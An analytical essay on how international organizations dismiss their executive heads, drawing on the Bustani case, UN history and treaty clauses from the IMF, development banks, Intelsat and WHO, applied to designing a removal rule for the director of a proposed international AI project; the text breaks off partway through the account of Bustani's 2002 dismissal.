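# Removal clauses for the heads of international organizations, and for the director of an international AI project

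## What removing the head of an international organization means

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty, with its own staff and budget. Its top official, the executive head, usually holds the title of director-general, secretary-general or president and serves a fixed term. Removal means the member states end that term early. The founding treaty normally contains rules for choosing the head, but rules for dismissing one are often minimal or missing.

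The gap matters more now that researchers have proposed that states build advanced AI together. The executive head of such a project (the "director") would have authority over very powerful systems, and someone would have to write the rule for removing the director.

### How organizations choose a head

Most large international organizations have three parts. Every member state has a seat in the plenary body, often called an assembly or conference. A smaller governing board of states supervises the work between plenary meetings. The secretariat, a permanent staff under the executive head, carries out the work.

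The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) follows this plan. The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) describes the OPCW's three organs: a Conference of the States Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation, for four years, and may renew the appointment once.

At the United Nations, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate. The UN Charter does not set a term length. Donaldson (2023), in *The appointment of the UN Secretary-General and other executive heads*, traces the five-year term to a 1946 General Assembly resolution, which left the Assembly and the Council free to change it later. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, notes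 that no rule limits the number of terms, although nobody has served more than two.

In *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations*, a report for the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey (2009) surveyed how UN organizations choose their heads and the terms on which those heads serve. They found that practice varies a good deal. The governing board of the International Civil Aviation Organization appoints the head itself, while the UN Secretary-General picks the heads of UN funds and programmes, in most cases after consulting their boards. The inspectors wanted every organization in the system to limit its head to two successive terms of at most five years each.

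Organizations that build technology can be run in yet another way. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends considering it as a model for AI. Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, each country had one vote in an Assembly of Parties. A second body, the Meeting of Signatories, weighted each member's vote by how much that member used the system. A Board of Governors oversaw daily management. For its first 15 years, though, Intelsat had no manager of its own, and COMSAT, a private American company, ran the network. A rule for dismissing a director would have had little effect then, because the person in charge worked for a contractor.

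### An organ and an employee

An executive head holds two positions at once. As an organ of the organization, the head exercises powers that the founding treaty attaches to the office, such as directing the secretariat and reporting to the members. As an employee, the head has a salary, benefits and a fixed-term contract, and has grounds for complaint if the employer breaks that contract. *Casenote: The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* calls this the "dual aspect" of the post and describes the first role as "constitutional".

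Members who see the head as an organ of the organization will want to replace the head much as a parliament replaces a prime minister, for loss of trust alone and without review by the courts. Anyone who sees the head as an employee will ask that dismissal require a stated reason, a hearing and a right of appeal to a judge.

In 2002, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani. The case went to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes between international organizations and their officials. The OPCW argued that Bustani was not a staff member, because its regulations placed staff under the Director-General's authority, and that his dismissal was a political decision by its highest political body. The Tribunal held that he was an international civil servant,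 because he received benefits under the staff rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbade him, like the inspectors, to take instructions from any government. Ending his appointment was therefore an administrative decision that the Tribunal could review, "even if it is based on political considerations".

The comment on the case observes that the judges treated Bustani as an employee as far as possible and only occasionally considered his wider role. That is a fair concern about the reasoning, and the ruling does not settle the status of every other head. Zahran and colleagues report that the UN's staff rules apply to the heads of UN funds and programmes but not to the Secretary-General, who is not a staff member. In some other organizations, the staff rules apply to the head only in part or not at all, so many provisions on misconduct do not cover the head. UNESCO addressed part of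 this uncertainty in 1999 by deciding to write the tribunal's jurisdiction into its Director-General's contract.

Staff rules suit an executive head badly even where they apply. The head normally takes the final decision in a misconduct case, which doesn't work when the head is the one under suspicion. Appeals can be just as awkward. Under the OPCW's staff procedure, a dismissed Director-General would have had to appeal first to an Appeals Council set up under his own authority, and then wait for his successor's final decision. Both sides in the Bustani case accepted that this arrangement made no sense.

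### Six ways a term can end or stop

Suppose a director named Moreau takes office on 1 January 2030 for a five-year term. The terms below have different meanings, although people often use "removal" for nearly all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Moreau's case |
|---|---|---|
| Removal for cause | Dismissal before the term ends, only on a ground stated in advance | In 2032 the members find that she hid a serious safety failure, which counts as misconduct under the treaty, and dismiss her |
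| Removal at will | Dismissal by the appointing body, which need not prove any stated ground | In 2032 the members decide that they would prefer someone else |
| No-confidence vote | A vote that the members no longer trust the head, with no finding of wrongdoing | In 2032 the members pass a motion declaring that she has lost their trust |
| Suspension | Temporary loss of powers during the examination of an allegation | Her deputy takes over for 90 days; she returns if the allegation fails |
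| Nonrenewal | A fixed term ends and the members do not reappoint the head | She serves until 31 December 2034 and then leaves |
| Pressed resignation | The head resigns because powerful members make it too hard to stay | Two large contributors threaten to withhold their payments, and she steps down in 2032 |

The choice between removal for cause and removal at will matters most for a director who is unpopular and honest. If Moreau refuses to give one member early access to a new model, she has broken no rule, so the members cannot remove her for cause. Under removal at will, they can remove her if that member gathers enough votes. But if Moreau were careless about risk while staying within the rules, a for-cause clause would protect her just as well, and the members might have to keep her until the end of 2034.

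A no-confidence vote is harder to classify, because its effect depends on what else the members have agreed. If the vote ends the appointment, it differs from removal at will in little more than wording. If it only invites the head to resign, as the first motion against Bustani did, the head can refuse and stay in office.

Nonrenewal needs no accusation and seems to be the mildest way to remove a head, but the possibility of it influences the head years before the term ends. Zahran and colleagues describe re-election as an implicit appraisal of the head's performance. For a UN Secretary-General, that appraisal depends on all five permanent members of the Security Council. Donaldson reports that former Secretaries-General and UN staff think wanting a second term weakens a first-term holder's independence.

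Resignation under pressure is the form of removal that the rules cover least. Donaldson's example is Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, who had lost the support of the Security Council's permanent members. On 10 November 1952 he announced his resignation, more than 14 months before his term was due to end. He stayed in office and kept making decisions while the permanent members argued for five months over a successor. In January 1953, under pressure from Washington, he let the FBI into the UN building to investigate the American staff. The General Assembly accepted his resignation only on 7 April 1953, at the meeting that appointed Dag Hammarskjöld.

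As Lie's last months show, a head's tenure can end politically long before the head's powers end legally. Somebody has to hold those powers in the meantime. Since 1998 the UN has had a Deputy Secretary-General who acts when the Secretary-General is absent. The resolution that created the post does not expressly cover a vacancy, though Donaldson thinks it reasonable to read it as covering one.

### What a joint AI project would change

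According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), several governments building advanced AI together would have to decide which company to hire, what limits to place on the AI's behaviour, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does; anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The proposal leaves these decisions to a vote of the members, and its attached draft treaty mentions no director, but someone would still have to carry the decisions out. A director might well have the authority to start training runs and approve deployments, and would probably control access to the weights and the computers.

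A bad director of an international AI project could do more lasting damage than the head of an ordinary organization. The head of an ordinary organization can waste money, sign foolish contracts or appoint the wrong people, but a successor can repair much of the damage. Nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copies. Delay would also be more dangerous, because five months of limbo like that under Lie would be long enough for a director to train a model, deploy it, or hand it to a friendly government.

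Control of the AI project would also depend on passwords, encryption keys and physical access to data centres, and a vote to remove the director would not by itself change who holds these. Forethought suggests splitting the encrypted weights among the founding members, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the weights, and fitting the data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could access. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. They might also restrain a director, but only if the director could not bypass them in the course of ordinary work.

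The last difference is that the director of an AI project may depend less on human staff. Staff can refuse an executive head's orders, and they can keep an organization running when the top post is empty. After Hammarskjöld died in September 1961, according to Donaldson, senior officials ran the UN for about six weeks without any formal transfer of the Secretary-General's powers. In an AI project, AI systems could do much of the work that those officials and their subordinates did, such as operating the computers, guarding the network or writing the next model's code. If the systems obey whoever holds the right credentials, a dismissed director who still holds them could keep giving orders, and the systems would carry them out whether or not they were lawful. Forethought's draft treaty would address part of this by requiring limits on the AI's design that prevent loyalty to any single person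 or country. It is an open question whether developers could make such limits reliable.

As of early December 2026, such a treaty-based project exists only in proposals. The closest is EFAI, a European lab that the French presidency announced on 2 December in *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), seven countries back the planned non-profit lab, which would combine public computing time with 800 million euros of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over 1 billion euros and that work on frontier models is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. Because the lab is a public-private venture, the power to dismiss its head may come from company or association law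 rather than a treaty.

Governments have also discussed a body that would oversee AI developed by others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body. The head of such a body could do harm by leaking secrets or ignoring violations, but would not control the AI systems it inspects.

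### The two errors

A removal clause can fail in two ways. It may leave a dangerous director in office because the grounds are too narrow, the vote is too hard to win, or the procedure is too slow. It may also let members remove an independent director for displeasing a powerful government.

In the Bustani case, the Administrative Tribunal reasoned that a fixed term protects a head's independence, and that officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if member states could end the term at their unfettered discretion. It accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, provided that the head could first present a defence before an independent and impartial body.

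On the same evidence, a clause that makes members less likely to keep a dangerous director makes them more likely to oust a sound one, and vice versa. Let p be the probability that the director is dangerous, K the harm from keeping a dangerous director and O the harm from ousting a sound one. Dismissal has the lower expected harm when p × K > (1 − p) × O, or equivalently when p > O / (K + O). If the two errors are equally harmful, the members should dismiss a director who is more likely than not to be dangerous. If keeping a dangerous director is nine times as harmful as ousting a sound one, a probability just above one in ten is enough.

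The high stakes of an AI project do not show whether its director should be easy or hard to remove, because they raise both K and O. K could be enormous, which is a reason to let the members dismiss the director easily. But a government that could oust the director whenever it liked could install an obedient one and then command the AI systems itself. Later directors would see this and give way sooner.

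Better evidence eases the conflict because it moves p towards zero or one and makes both errors rarer. Suspension also helps, because the members can take away the director's powers while they are still unsure and restore them if the allegation fails. But suspension can be abused, since a government that wants to keep the director out of one important decision needs only a well-timed accusation.

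## What founding treaties say about dismissal

Founding treaties differ widely on dismissal, and some have no rule on it. The table below compares eleven treaties adopted between 1944 and 1971. Five created financial institutions: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, and the Inter-American, African and Asian development banks. Another created Intelsat, the satellite network. The remaining five created the Organization of American States (OAS), the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the International Refugee Organization, which helped people displaced by the Second World War.

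Members of the financial institutions hold votes largely in proportion to their financial stakes. "Total voting power" in the table means all of those votes, including those of absent members.

| Organization | Who may dismiss the head | Ground | Vote | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Executive Board | None required | Majority of votes cast | XII, section 4(a) |
| World Bank | Executive Directors | None required | Majority of votes cast | V, section 5(a) |
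| Inter-American Development Bank (1959 text) | Board of Governors | None required | Majority of total voting power | VIII, section 5(a) |
| African Development Bank | Board of Governors | None required | Majority of total voting power, including a majority of the African members' voting power | 36 |
| Asian Development Bank | Board of Governors | None required | Two-thirds of all governors, holding at least two-thirds of total voting power | 34 |
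| Intelsat | Board of Governors | "For cause" | Four or more governors with two-thirds of the weighted vote, or all governors but three | XI(b), with the vote in IX(j) |
| OAS | General Assembly | The organization's "proper functioning" demands it | Two-thirds of member states | 116 |
| International Refugee Organization | Executive Committee, then General Council | Exceptional circumstances, and conduct that warrants it | Two-thirds of the committee's members, then confirmation | 8(3) |
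| WHO | No rule | – | – | 31 |
| WIPO | No rule | – | – | 9(3) |
| IOM | No rule | – | – | 13 |

In three of the eleven treaties, the article on the head's appointment contains no rule on dismissal. This count covers only these eleven treaties, nearly half of which created lenders, and it leaves out some of the best-known organizations. Two of the omitted treaties, the UN Charter and the Chemical Weapons Convention, provide for appointing the head but have no clause on dismissal. The convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, allows its council to dismiss the Director-General by a vote of two-thirds of all member states. Article 46 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, allows an absolute majority of the member states to remove the Prosecutor for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job.

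### Dismissal at will in the financial institutions

The IMF's Articles of Agreement set out the dismissal rule in one sentence: "The Managing Director shall cease to hold office when the Executive Board so decides." The 1944 text in Papers Past, an online archive of New Zealand's historical publications, differs only in calling the board "the Executive Directors". The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* apply the same rule to the bank's President. Under both agreements, the board can dismiss the organization's head without giving a reason, a warning or a hearing.

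Neither agreement sets a special majority for dismissal, so the ordinary rule of a majority of the votes cast applies. The quorum for a meeting is a majority of the directors, who must together hold at least half of the total voting power. In theory, directors with little more than a quarter of all the votes could dismiss the head at a meeting that only just met the quorum.

Under both agreements, the head chairs the board that decides on the dismissal and has a deciding vote if the board is evenly split. Nothing in the two articles suspends that vote when the board is considering the head's own dismissal. An exact tie is unlikely when members hold thousands of votes each, but it could easily happen in an AI project with eight members and one vote each. Anyone who borrows the IMF's sentence should add that the head may not chair the meeting or vote on the matter.

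The three regional banks avoid this problem because their governors take the decision. Each member has one governor, so the Board of Governors is the bank's plenary body, and the president may not be a governor. The banks differ in how hard they make dismissal compared with election:

- **African Development Bank.** The same majority elects and dismisses the president.
- **Inter-American Development Bank.** Under the 1959 agreement, which the OAS reproduces, electing a president took a majority of the governors who also held a majority of the voting power. Dismissing one took only the majority of voting power.
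- **Asian Development Bank.** A majority of the governors with a majority of the voting power elects the president, but dismissal takes two-thirds of both.

The United States initially held 42 percent of the Inter-American bank's capital, according to Lichtenstein (2018), in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context*. With a few partners, it could have dismissed a president whom most member countries wanted to keep, but it could not have installed a successor without the support of more than half the governors. The danger at the Asian bank is the opposite, because a president who has lost the support of most members can stay in office as long as slightly more than a third of the governors, or governors with slightly more than a third of the votes, remain loyal.

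To protect its African members, the African Development Bank requires more than half of the African vote, as well as a majority of all votes, to remove its president. Lichtenstein puts the African members' share of the capital at 60 percent and the outside members' share at 40 percent. If votes follow capital, the outside members cannot remove a president by themselves even if they all agree, but the African members can if they are nearly united. An AI project could use the same rule to protect the states that supply less of the money or computing power.

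The African bank's clause is also the only one of the eight that mentions suspension. In the copy of the agreement that the Parliament of Australia published, five governors from five different constituencies can force a meeting on suspending the president. If the governors then suspend the president, they appoint an acting one. Critics of the president can therefore get a meeting quickly, but suspension has little advantage over removal because it takes the same majority.

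### Clauses that require a ground

The *Charter of the Organization of American States* (1997) allows the General Assembly to remove the Secretary General "whenever the proper functioning of the Organization so demands". This ground is loose because it does not require wrongdoing. It would cover a Secretary General who fell seriously ill or could no longer work with half the members. It could also cover one whom a large contributor had decided to boycott, because a boycott stops an organization from functioning properly. The Secretary General's protection comes mostly from the voting rule. Two-thirds of the member states must support removal, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against.

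The Assembly may also remove the Assistant Secretary General, or both officials together, by the same vote. Under the Charter, the Assistant Secretary General takes over if the top post falls vacant. If both posts are vacant, the Permanent Council, where the members' ambassadors sit, elects a substitute. This provision matters to drafters because a deputy who shared in the misconduct would be a poor successor.

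#### Intelsat

Intelsat's Board of Governors appointed the Director General, but the Assembly of Parties, the plenary body, had to confirm the choice. The Board could remove the Director General without the Assembly, "for cause" and "on its own authority". The wording comes from the copy of *Article XI* on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA.

Article VI made the Board's authority to dismiss the Director General hard to challenge, because it barred each organ of Intelsat from nullifying, delaying or interfering with a power that the agreement gave to another organ. The Assembly could express a view on a dismissal, and the Board had to consider it, but the Assembly apparently had no power to reinstate the Director General.

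Article XI does not define "cause", provide for a hearing, or specify who decides whether cause exists. In practice the Board would have decided, and its decision would have stood unless a tribunal later disagreed. The requirement of cause still prevented the Board from dismissing the Director General without giving a reason. It probably would not have stopped a Board willing to describe a policy disagreement as a failure to follow its directives, since the same article required the Director General to follow them.

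The vote comes from the Board's general rules, which are in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The Board had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, it could decide a question of substance in either of two ways:

1. At least four governors voted in favour, and together they held at least two-thirds of the weighted vote.
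2. All the governors but three voted in favour, whatever their weight.

Each governor's weight depended on how much the members he represented used the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total. Suppose a board had 20 governors and one of them held the full 40 percent. That governor could block the first route alone, because the other 19 would have only 60 percent between them. But 17 governors could still use the second route, so the largest user needed three allies to save a Director General. (Forethought's account places the weighted voting in the Meeting of Signatories. Under the treaty, each signatory had one vote in that body, and the weighting applied on the Board.)

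Intelsat also had a rule for the period after a dismissal. JAXA's *Article X* lists naming an acting head among the Board's functions, alongside appointment and removal. The acting Director General had to be a senior Intelsat officer and could exercise all the powers of the post, so the organization would not have been left without someone in charge, as the UN briefly was in 1961.

This rule would have allowed a Board that disliked the Assembly's choice of Director General to dismiss that person and work for many months with an acting head whom most members had never approved. The drafters may not have intended this. The agreement required the Board to fill the vacancy "as expeditiously as possible", but an acting head served until the Assembly confirmed a permanent one, and the Assembly normally met every two years. The Board could ask for an extraordinary meeting only on certain other subjects,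 such as a member's withdrawal. Any other request needed the support of a third of the member states.

#### The International Refugee Organization

The constitution of the International Refugee Organization (1946) gave its members two ways to end the Director-General's service. The first was through the Director-General's contract, which had to include a clause allowing either side to end it with six months' notice. The constitution did not require a reason.

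The second way was for "exceptional circumstances". The Executive Committee could relieve the Director-General of all duties if, in its opinion, "his conduct is such as to warrant such action". This required a two-thirds majority of the committee's nine members, or six votes. The General Council, where every member state had one vote, then had to confirm the decision. The constitution set no special majority for confirmation, so a simple majority of the members present and voting would have been enough.

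Under this arrangement, a small committee can meet within days and stop a head who is doing harm, and the full membership reviews the decision afterwards. The Council could refuse to confirm the decision if the committee acted out of spite or under pressure from one government, whereas Intelsat's Board faced no such check.

The clause, however, sets no deadline for the Council's vote. The Council had to meet at least once a year, or twice a year during the organization's first three years, and the committee could call a special session whenever it thought one necessary. A committee that doubted its support in the Council had good reason to wait. A third of the Council's members could also demand a session, but they had to send the request to the Director-General, who then had thirty days to convene the session. After a dismissal, that request might well go to an acting head whom the committee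 had just appointed.

The constitution also does not specify what would happen if the Council withheld its approval. The Director-General would presumably return to work, since the committee's decision depended on that approval. But the committee could appoint an acting head only when "a vacancy occurs", and it is unclear whether a post is vacant while its holder waits for the Council to vote. A modern version of the clause should state that the head loses all powers immediately, that the decision lapses unless the plenary body confirms it by a fixed date, and that a named deputy acts as head in the meantime.

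### Whether the clauses cluster

All five financial institutions in the table have a removal clause, and so does Intelsat, the only one of the eleven organizations that ran a large technical facility. Two of the other five have one. This apparent pattern might mean that states insist on a removal clause when the head controls money or expensive equipment. If so, it would be a useful precedent for an AI project.

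A rough calculation seems at first to support the guess. If the three treaties that don't mention dismissal were picked at random from the eleven, the chance that all three would belong to the five organizations that neither lend money nor operate facilities would be 10 in 165, or about 6 percent.

But that figure counts the eleven treaties as independent, and the five financial ones are not. Lichtenstein says each development bank built on the charters of earlier banks. Delegations negotiated the IMF and World Bank agreements at the same conference in 1944, and the drafters of the Asian Development Bank's charter drew on those of the World Bank, the Inter-American bank and the African bank. She suggests that copying helps a new bank start work sooner and gain credibility, because investors already know the arrangements.

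If the five financial treaties count as a single case, seven cases remain and the probability of the pattern arising by chance rises to 10 in 35, or about 29 percent, so the pattern is weak evidence. CERN's clause fits the guess about facilities, but states also wrote removal rules for the OAS, the refugee organization and the International Criminal Court, which neither lend money nor run machines.

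Drafters who copied the World Bank's clause kept dismissal at will but changed the vote required. The Asian bank's founders raised it from a simple majority to two-thirds, and the African bank added its second count for African members. These changes look deliberate, because copying alone would have kept the simple majority. States that accepted dismissal without a stated reason still disagreed about how many members should have to support it.

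### Where the rules are when the treaty has none

A treaty without a dismissal clause usually leaves dismissal to another document. Under Article 31 of WHO's constitution (Papers Past print), the Health Assembly appoints the Director-General "on such terms as the Health Assembly may determine". WIPO's convention (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1970) guarantees the Director General a term of at least six years and leaves all other conditions of the appointment to the General Assembly. IOM's constitution requires a contract that its Council approves and the Council's chairman signs. In each case the members can write a dismissal rule without amending the treaty.

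WHO has done so in the head's contract. WHO's *Contract of the Director-General* (2022) is the agreement with Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus for the term from 16 August 2022 to 15 August 2027. It allows the Health Assembly to end the contract early on these conditions:

- the Executive Board proposes it
- the Assembly first hears the Director-General
- the Director-General receives at least six months' written notice
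- there are "reasons of exceptional gravity likely to prejudice the interests of the Organization".

Under a separate clause, if the parties cannot settle a dispute about the contract, the tribunal named in WHO's staff rules makes the final decision.

This contract protects the head better than any of the eight treaty clauses in the table, none of which requires a hearing. The refugee organization came closest to requiring one, because its Director-General or a representative attended and could speak at every meeting of the committee and the Council. WHO's ground for dismissal, "exceptional gravity", is also stricter than the one in the OAS Charter, but it covers more than misconduct. A head who became permanently unable to work might be dismissed under it.

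WHO's six-month notice period would be dangerous in an AI project. Suppose Moreau, the director from the earlier example, served under WHO's terms and the members voted to dismiss her on 1 March 2032 for hiding a safety failure. Her contract would run until at least 1 September. WHO's contract has no clause on suspension, and nothing else in it removes the head's powers during the notice period. WHO's members might accept that risk, but the members of an AI project would need to end the director's authority on the day of the vote while still paying her for the six months.

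WHO's contract also makes resignation easier than dismissal. The Director-General can resign with six months' notice, and the Executive Board may accept the resignation on the Assembly's behalf. Dismissal has to go through both the Board and the Assembly. Members who want a head to leave quietly therefore have a reason to press for a resignation, which avoids a public hearing and a vote of the whole membership.

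WHO signs a new contract for each term, but the dismissal clause has been stable. The contract that began in July 2003 has the same wording, as does an earlier draft, so copying is evidently as common in contracts as in bank charters.

Between terms of office, a contract is much easier to change than a treaty. The Health Assembly can revise the Director-General's contract before a new one takes office and signs it. Changing the World Bank's charter takes three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the voting power, and Lichtenstein notes that the United States holds just over 15 percent, enough to veto a change. An AI project whose members expect to learn from early mistakes might therefore prefer to use the contract. During a term, however, the contract is harder to change than the treaty because it binds both sides. WHO's contract lets the Assembly adjust the Director-General's pay to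 match changes for other staff, but gives it no similar right to rewrite the dismissal clause. If members discovered in the second year that the clause was too weak, they would probably need the head's consent to strengthen it.

Lower-level rules matter even when the treaty has a dismissal clause. The *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund* give the Managing Director a five-year contract, although the treaty article on the post sets no term. The World Bank's agreement lets the Executive Directors dismiss the President, but the article that does so contains no procedure for investigating misconduct. The board's code of conduct, as the World Bank (2020) describes it, allows an Ethics Committee of the board to investigate alleged misconduct by the President. Staff regulations may add more rules. WHO's contract applies them to the Director-General only "in so far as they may be applicable",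 so it is open to dispute which disciplinary rules cover the post.

Rules at different levels can also conflict. The treaty clauses of the IMF and the World Bank end the head's *office*, while WHO's clause ends a *contract*. If the IMF's board dismissed a Managing Director in the second year of a five-year contract, the treaty would end that person's office, but they might still have a claim to the remaining three years' pay. Under the resignation clause in WHO's contract, the Director-General ceases to hold the appointment and the contract ends. The dismissal clause mentions only the contract. Presumably the appointment ends too, but a dismissed director who controlled an AI system could use the omission to argue for staying in charge until a tribunal had ruled. A sentence in the treaty would remove that argument if it ended the director's office and authority at the moment of the vote and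 left only money for the tribunal to decide.

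## Whether a treaty needs a removal clause

Some treaties may have no rule on dismissal because they were drafted in haste. But drafters can also have good reasons for omitting one, and anyone who proposes a removal clause for an AI project should be able to answer those reasons.

### The case for leaving dismissal out

The strongest reason to omit a removal clause is to protect the head's independence. If members can dismiss the head, the threat of dismissal can influence his decisions even when nobody voices it. For example, a chief weapons inspector who knows that one government could gather the votes to dismiss him may decide to inspect another country's factories that year instead, and nobody outside his office will learn why. If the treaty contains no dismissal procedure, that government has none to invoke against him.

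A fixed term also limits the damage a bad head can do. If serious trouble is equally likely to start on any day of a four-year term, the members will put up with it for two years on average. That may be expensive and embarrassing, but most organizations would survive it, and the members would avoid a public fight over the evidence.

Debating a removal clause can also make a treaty harder to finish. It makes each delegation imagine the head as a rival's agent, and it can reopen a settled agreement on who chooses the head. The subject is especially awkward when the negotiators all know who the first head will be. A distinguished candidate may hesitate to accept a post whose terms dwell on being dismissed in disgrace.

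A removal clause may be unnecessary. Many national legal systems presume that whoever can appoint an official can also dismiss them. If the same presumption holds for international organizations, the members can already remove the head. A clause listing grounds for removal could even weaken that power, because a court might treat the list as complete, and no drafter can foresee every way a head might fail.

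The arguments from independence and from implied power conflict. If the members have an implied power to dismiss the head whenever they like, the head is as exposed to threats as the Managing Director of the IMF. Someone who favors leaving the clause out can answer that the members do have the power but find it very hard to use, because they must justify an act that the treaty never mentions. They would accept that difficulty to get rid of a criminal, but not to get rid of someone who had merely annoyed one of them. This combined argument is better than either half, and it can be tested against history. If it is right, powerful members should seldom try to oust a head for political reasons where a treaty has no removal clause, and they should usually fail when they do.

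### The drafting of the UN Charter

The UN Charter does not specify the Secretary-General's term or conditions of service, and the omission may have been deliberate. In 1944 the great powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, and proposed that the Charter specify both, but the text that states adopted at San Francisco in June 1945 left them out.

According to the United Nations' *Article 97*, a digest of early practice on the Secretary-General's appointment, supporters of Trygve Lie cited the San Francisco records in the General Assembly in 1950. They said the records showed that the drafters of the Charter had struck out the term of office so that a veto could not prevent a Secretary-General's re-election. The reasoning seems to be that a term written into the Charter would run out on a fixed date, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could then end the Secretary-General's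 service by withholding consent to re-election.

Those delegates were trying to win a vote on extending Lie's term, so they had a motive to read the records this way. Their explanation is also about the length of the term, not dismissal. Drafters who feared that a great power might use its veto to get rid of a Secretary-General would probably have disliked a dismissal clause too, but that is an inference the delegates did not make.

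Fleischhauer (2004), a former judge of the International Court of Justice, is more cautious in *Le secrétaire général des Nations unies*. He calls it pointless to speculate about why the Charter has so few rules on the Secretary-General, but suggests that the conference may have run short of time or may have feared that discussing the office's powers would start new political quarrels. Both explanations are consistent with negotiators avoiding an awkward subject, though Fleischhauer is writing about the lack of rules in general and does not mention dismissal.

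Governments had thought about how to dismiss the UN's other staff. The Preparatory Commission of the United Nations (1945), which planned the organization in the months after the San Francisco conference, wanted the Secretary-General to be able to end a staff member's contract for serious misconduct or persistently poor work. It also wanted protections for staff, including procedures for inquiry and appeal, and it opposed ending anyone's appointment to make room for a person of another nationality. The planners may have decided that nobody should be able to dismiss the Secretary-General, or they may not have considered the question.

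The UN General Assembly (1946) had another chance to address removal when it set the terms of the first appointment, including the five-year term. The United Nations digest lists the other terms: a net salary of 20,000 dollars, an equal allowance for official entertaining and similar expenses, a furnished residence, a pension of half the salary, and a restriction on taking government posts afterwards. The digest lists no term on dismissal. The Assembly wanted terms that would allow "a man of eminence and high attainment" to take the job, which gives some indirect support to the idea that governments avoid dismissal clauses for fear of putting off good candidates.

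None of these statements gives a reason for omitting a dismissal clause. The Charter's drafters may have left it out to protect the Secretary-General's independence, but that remains conjecture.

### Soviet pressure on Lie and Hammarskjöld

The Soviet Union turned against Lie after he supported the UN's intervention in Korea in 1950. It could not dismiss him, but his five-year term was due to end early in 1951 and it could veto a second one. In October 1950 the Security Council asked the five permanent members to settle the matter in private. They failed, and the Council reported that it could recommend nobody.

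The General Assembly then acted without a recommendation, deciding by 46 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, that Lie "shall be continued in office" for three years. According to the United Nations digest, the Soviet Union and its allies argued that an extension amounted to a reappointment and therefore needed the Council's recommendation. Lie's supporters replied that the power to appoint a Secretary-General included the right to modify the tenure.

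If that reply allows the Assembly to lengthen a sitting Secretary-General's term on its own authority, it is hard to see why the Assembly could not also shorten the term, even to a single day. In defending Lie, his friends had come close to claiming that the Assembly had an implied power of dismissal. One delegation with doubts about the resolution held that the Assembly could change the term for later appointments but not for one it had already made. That reading would better protect a sitting Secretary-General, but the Assembly did not adopt it.

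Some opponents announced that their governments would not recognize Lie as Secretary-General after the extension. Fleischhauer describes what followed as a boycott by a group of members that included a permanent member of the Council. The Soviet Union had lost the vote by a wide margin and had no dismissal clause to use, but it made the job so difficult that Lie announced his resignation two years later.

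Soviet pressure on Dag Hammarskjöld was more open. In October 1960, during the UN operation in the Congo, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the General Assembly that he had no confidence in Hammarskjöld and invited him to resign. In February 1961, after the murder of the former Congolese prime minister Patrice Lumumba, a Soviet draft resolution called for Hammarskjöld's dismissal (catalogued in Security Council Report's *S/4706*).

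Hammarskjöld replied on 15 February, in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1961). He told the Council that he would normally see losing the confidence of one permanent member as a reason to resign, and he did not argue that the Charter protected him from dismissal. He refused to resign this time because the Soviet Union had also made clear that it would accept no successor. It wanted to replace the Secretary-General with a committee of three, which Hammarskjöld thought could not function. He said he would stay unless the countries outside both Cold War blocs wanted him to go, and that whatever the members decided would be "my law".

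By this standard, a Secretary-General should normally leave when any one of the Security Council's five permanent members objects. None of the treaty clauses in the previous section makes removal so easy. Hammarskjöld's reason was that a Secretary-General can do little if a great power ignores him, though he admitted that he might have to carry on with "means desperately weak". But his standard implies that the lack of a removal clause did not make him feel secure in office.

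The Council rejected the Soviet draft by a large majority. The Soviet Union broke off relations with Hammarskjöld, who remained in office until his death that September. He kept his post because the Soviet Union lacked votes, so he would also have kept it under a removal clause that required a majority.

These two episodes suggest that a head can face threats even when the treaty has no dismissal clause. They are weak evidence, because both involve the same government at the height of the Cold War, and the records would not show any threats that the lack of a clause deterred.

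### How the OPCW dismissed Bustani

The Bustani case is a better test because the members went through with the dismissal. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the Conference of the States Parties renewed it by acclamation until 12 May 2005. His contract allowed him to resign but, as he later pointed out, gave the organization no right to end it early.

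According to the Administrative Tribunal, the United States, a major contributor to the budget, criticized Bustani's management on 28 February 2002 and asked him to resign. He refused. On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, inviting him to announce that he would leave by the end of the month. The motion failed, with 17 members voting for it, 5 voting against and 18 abstaining.

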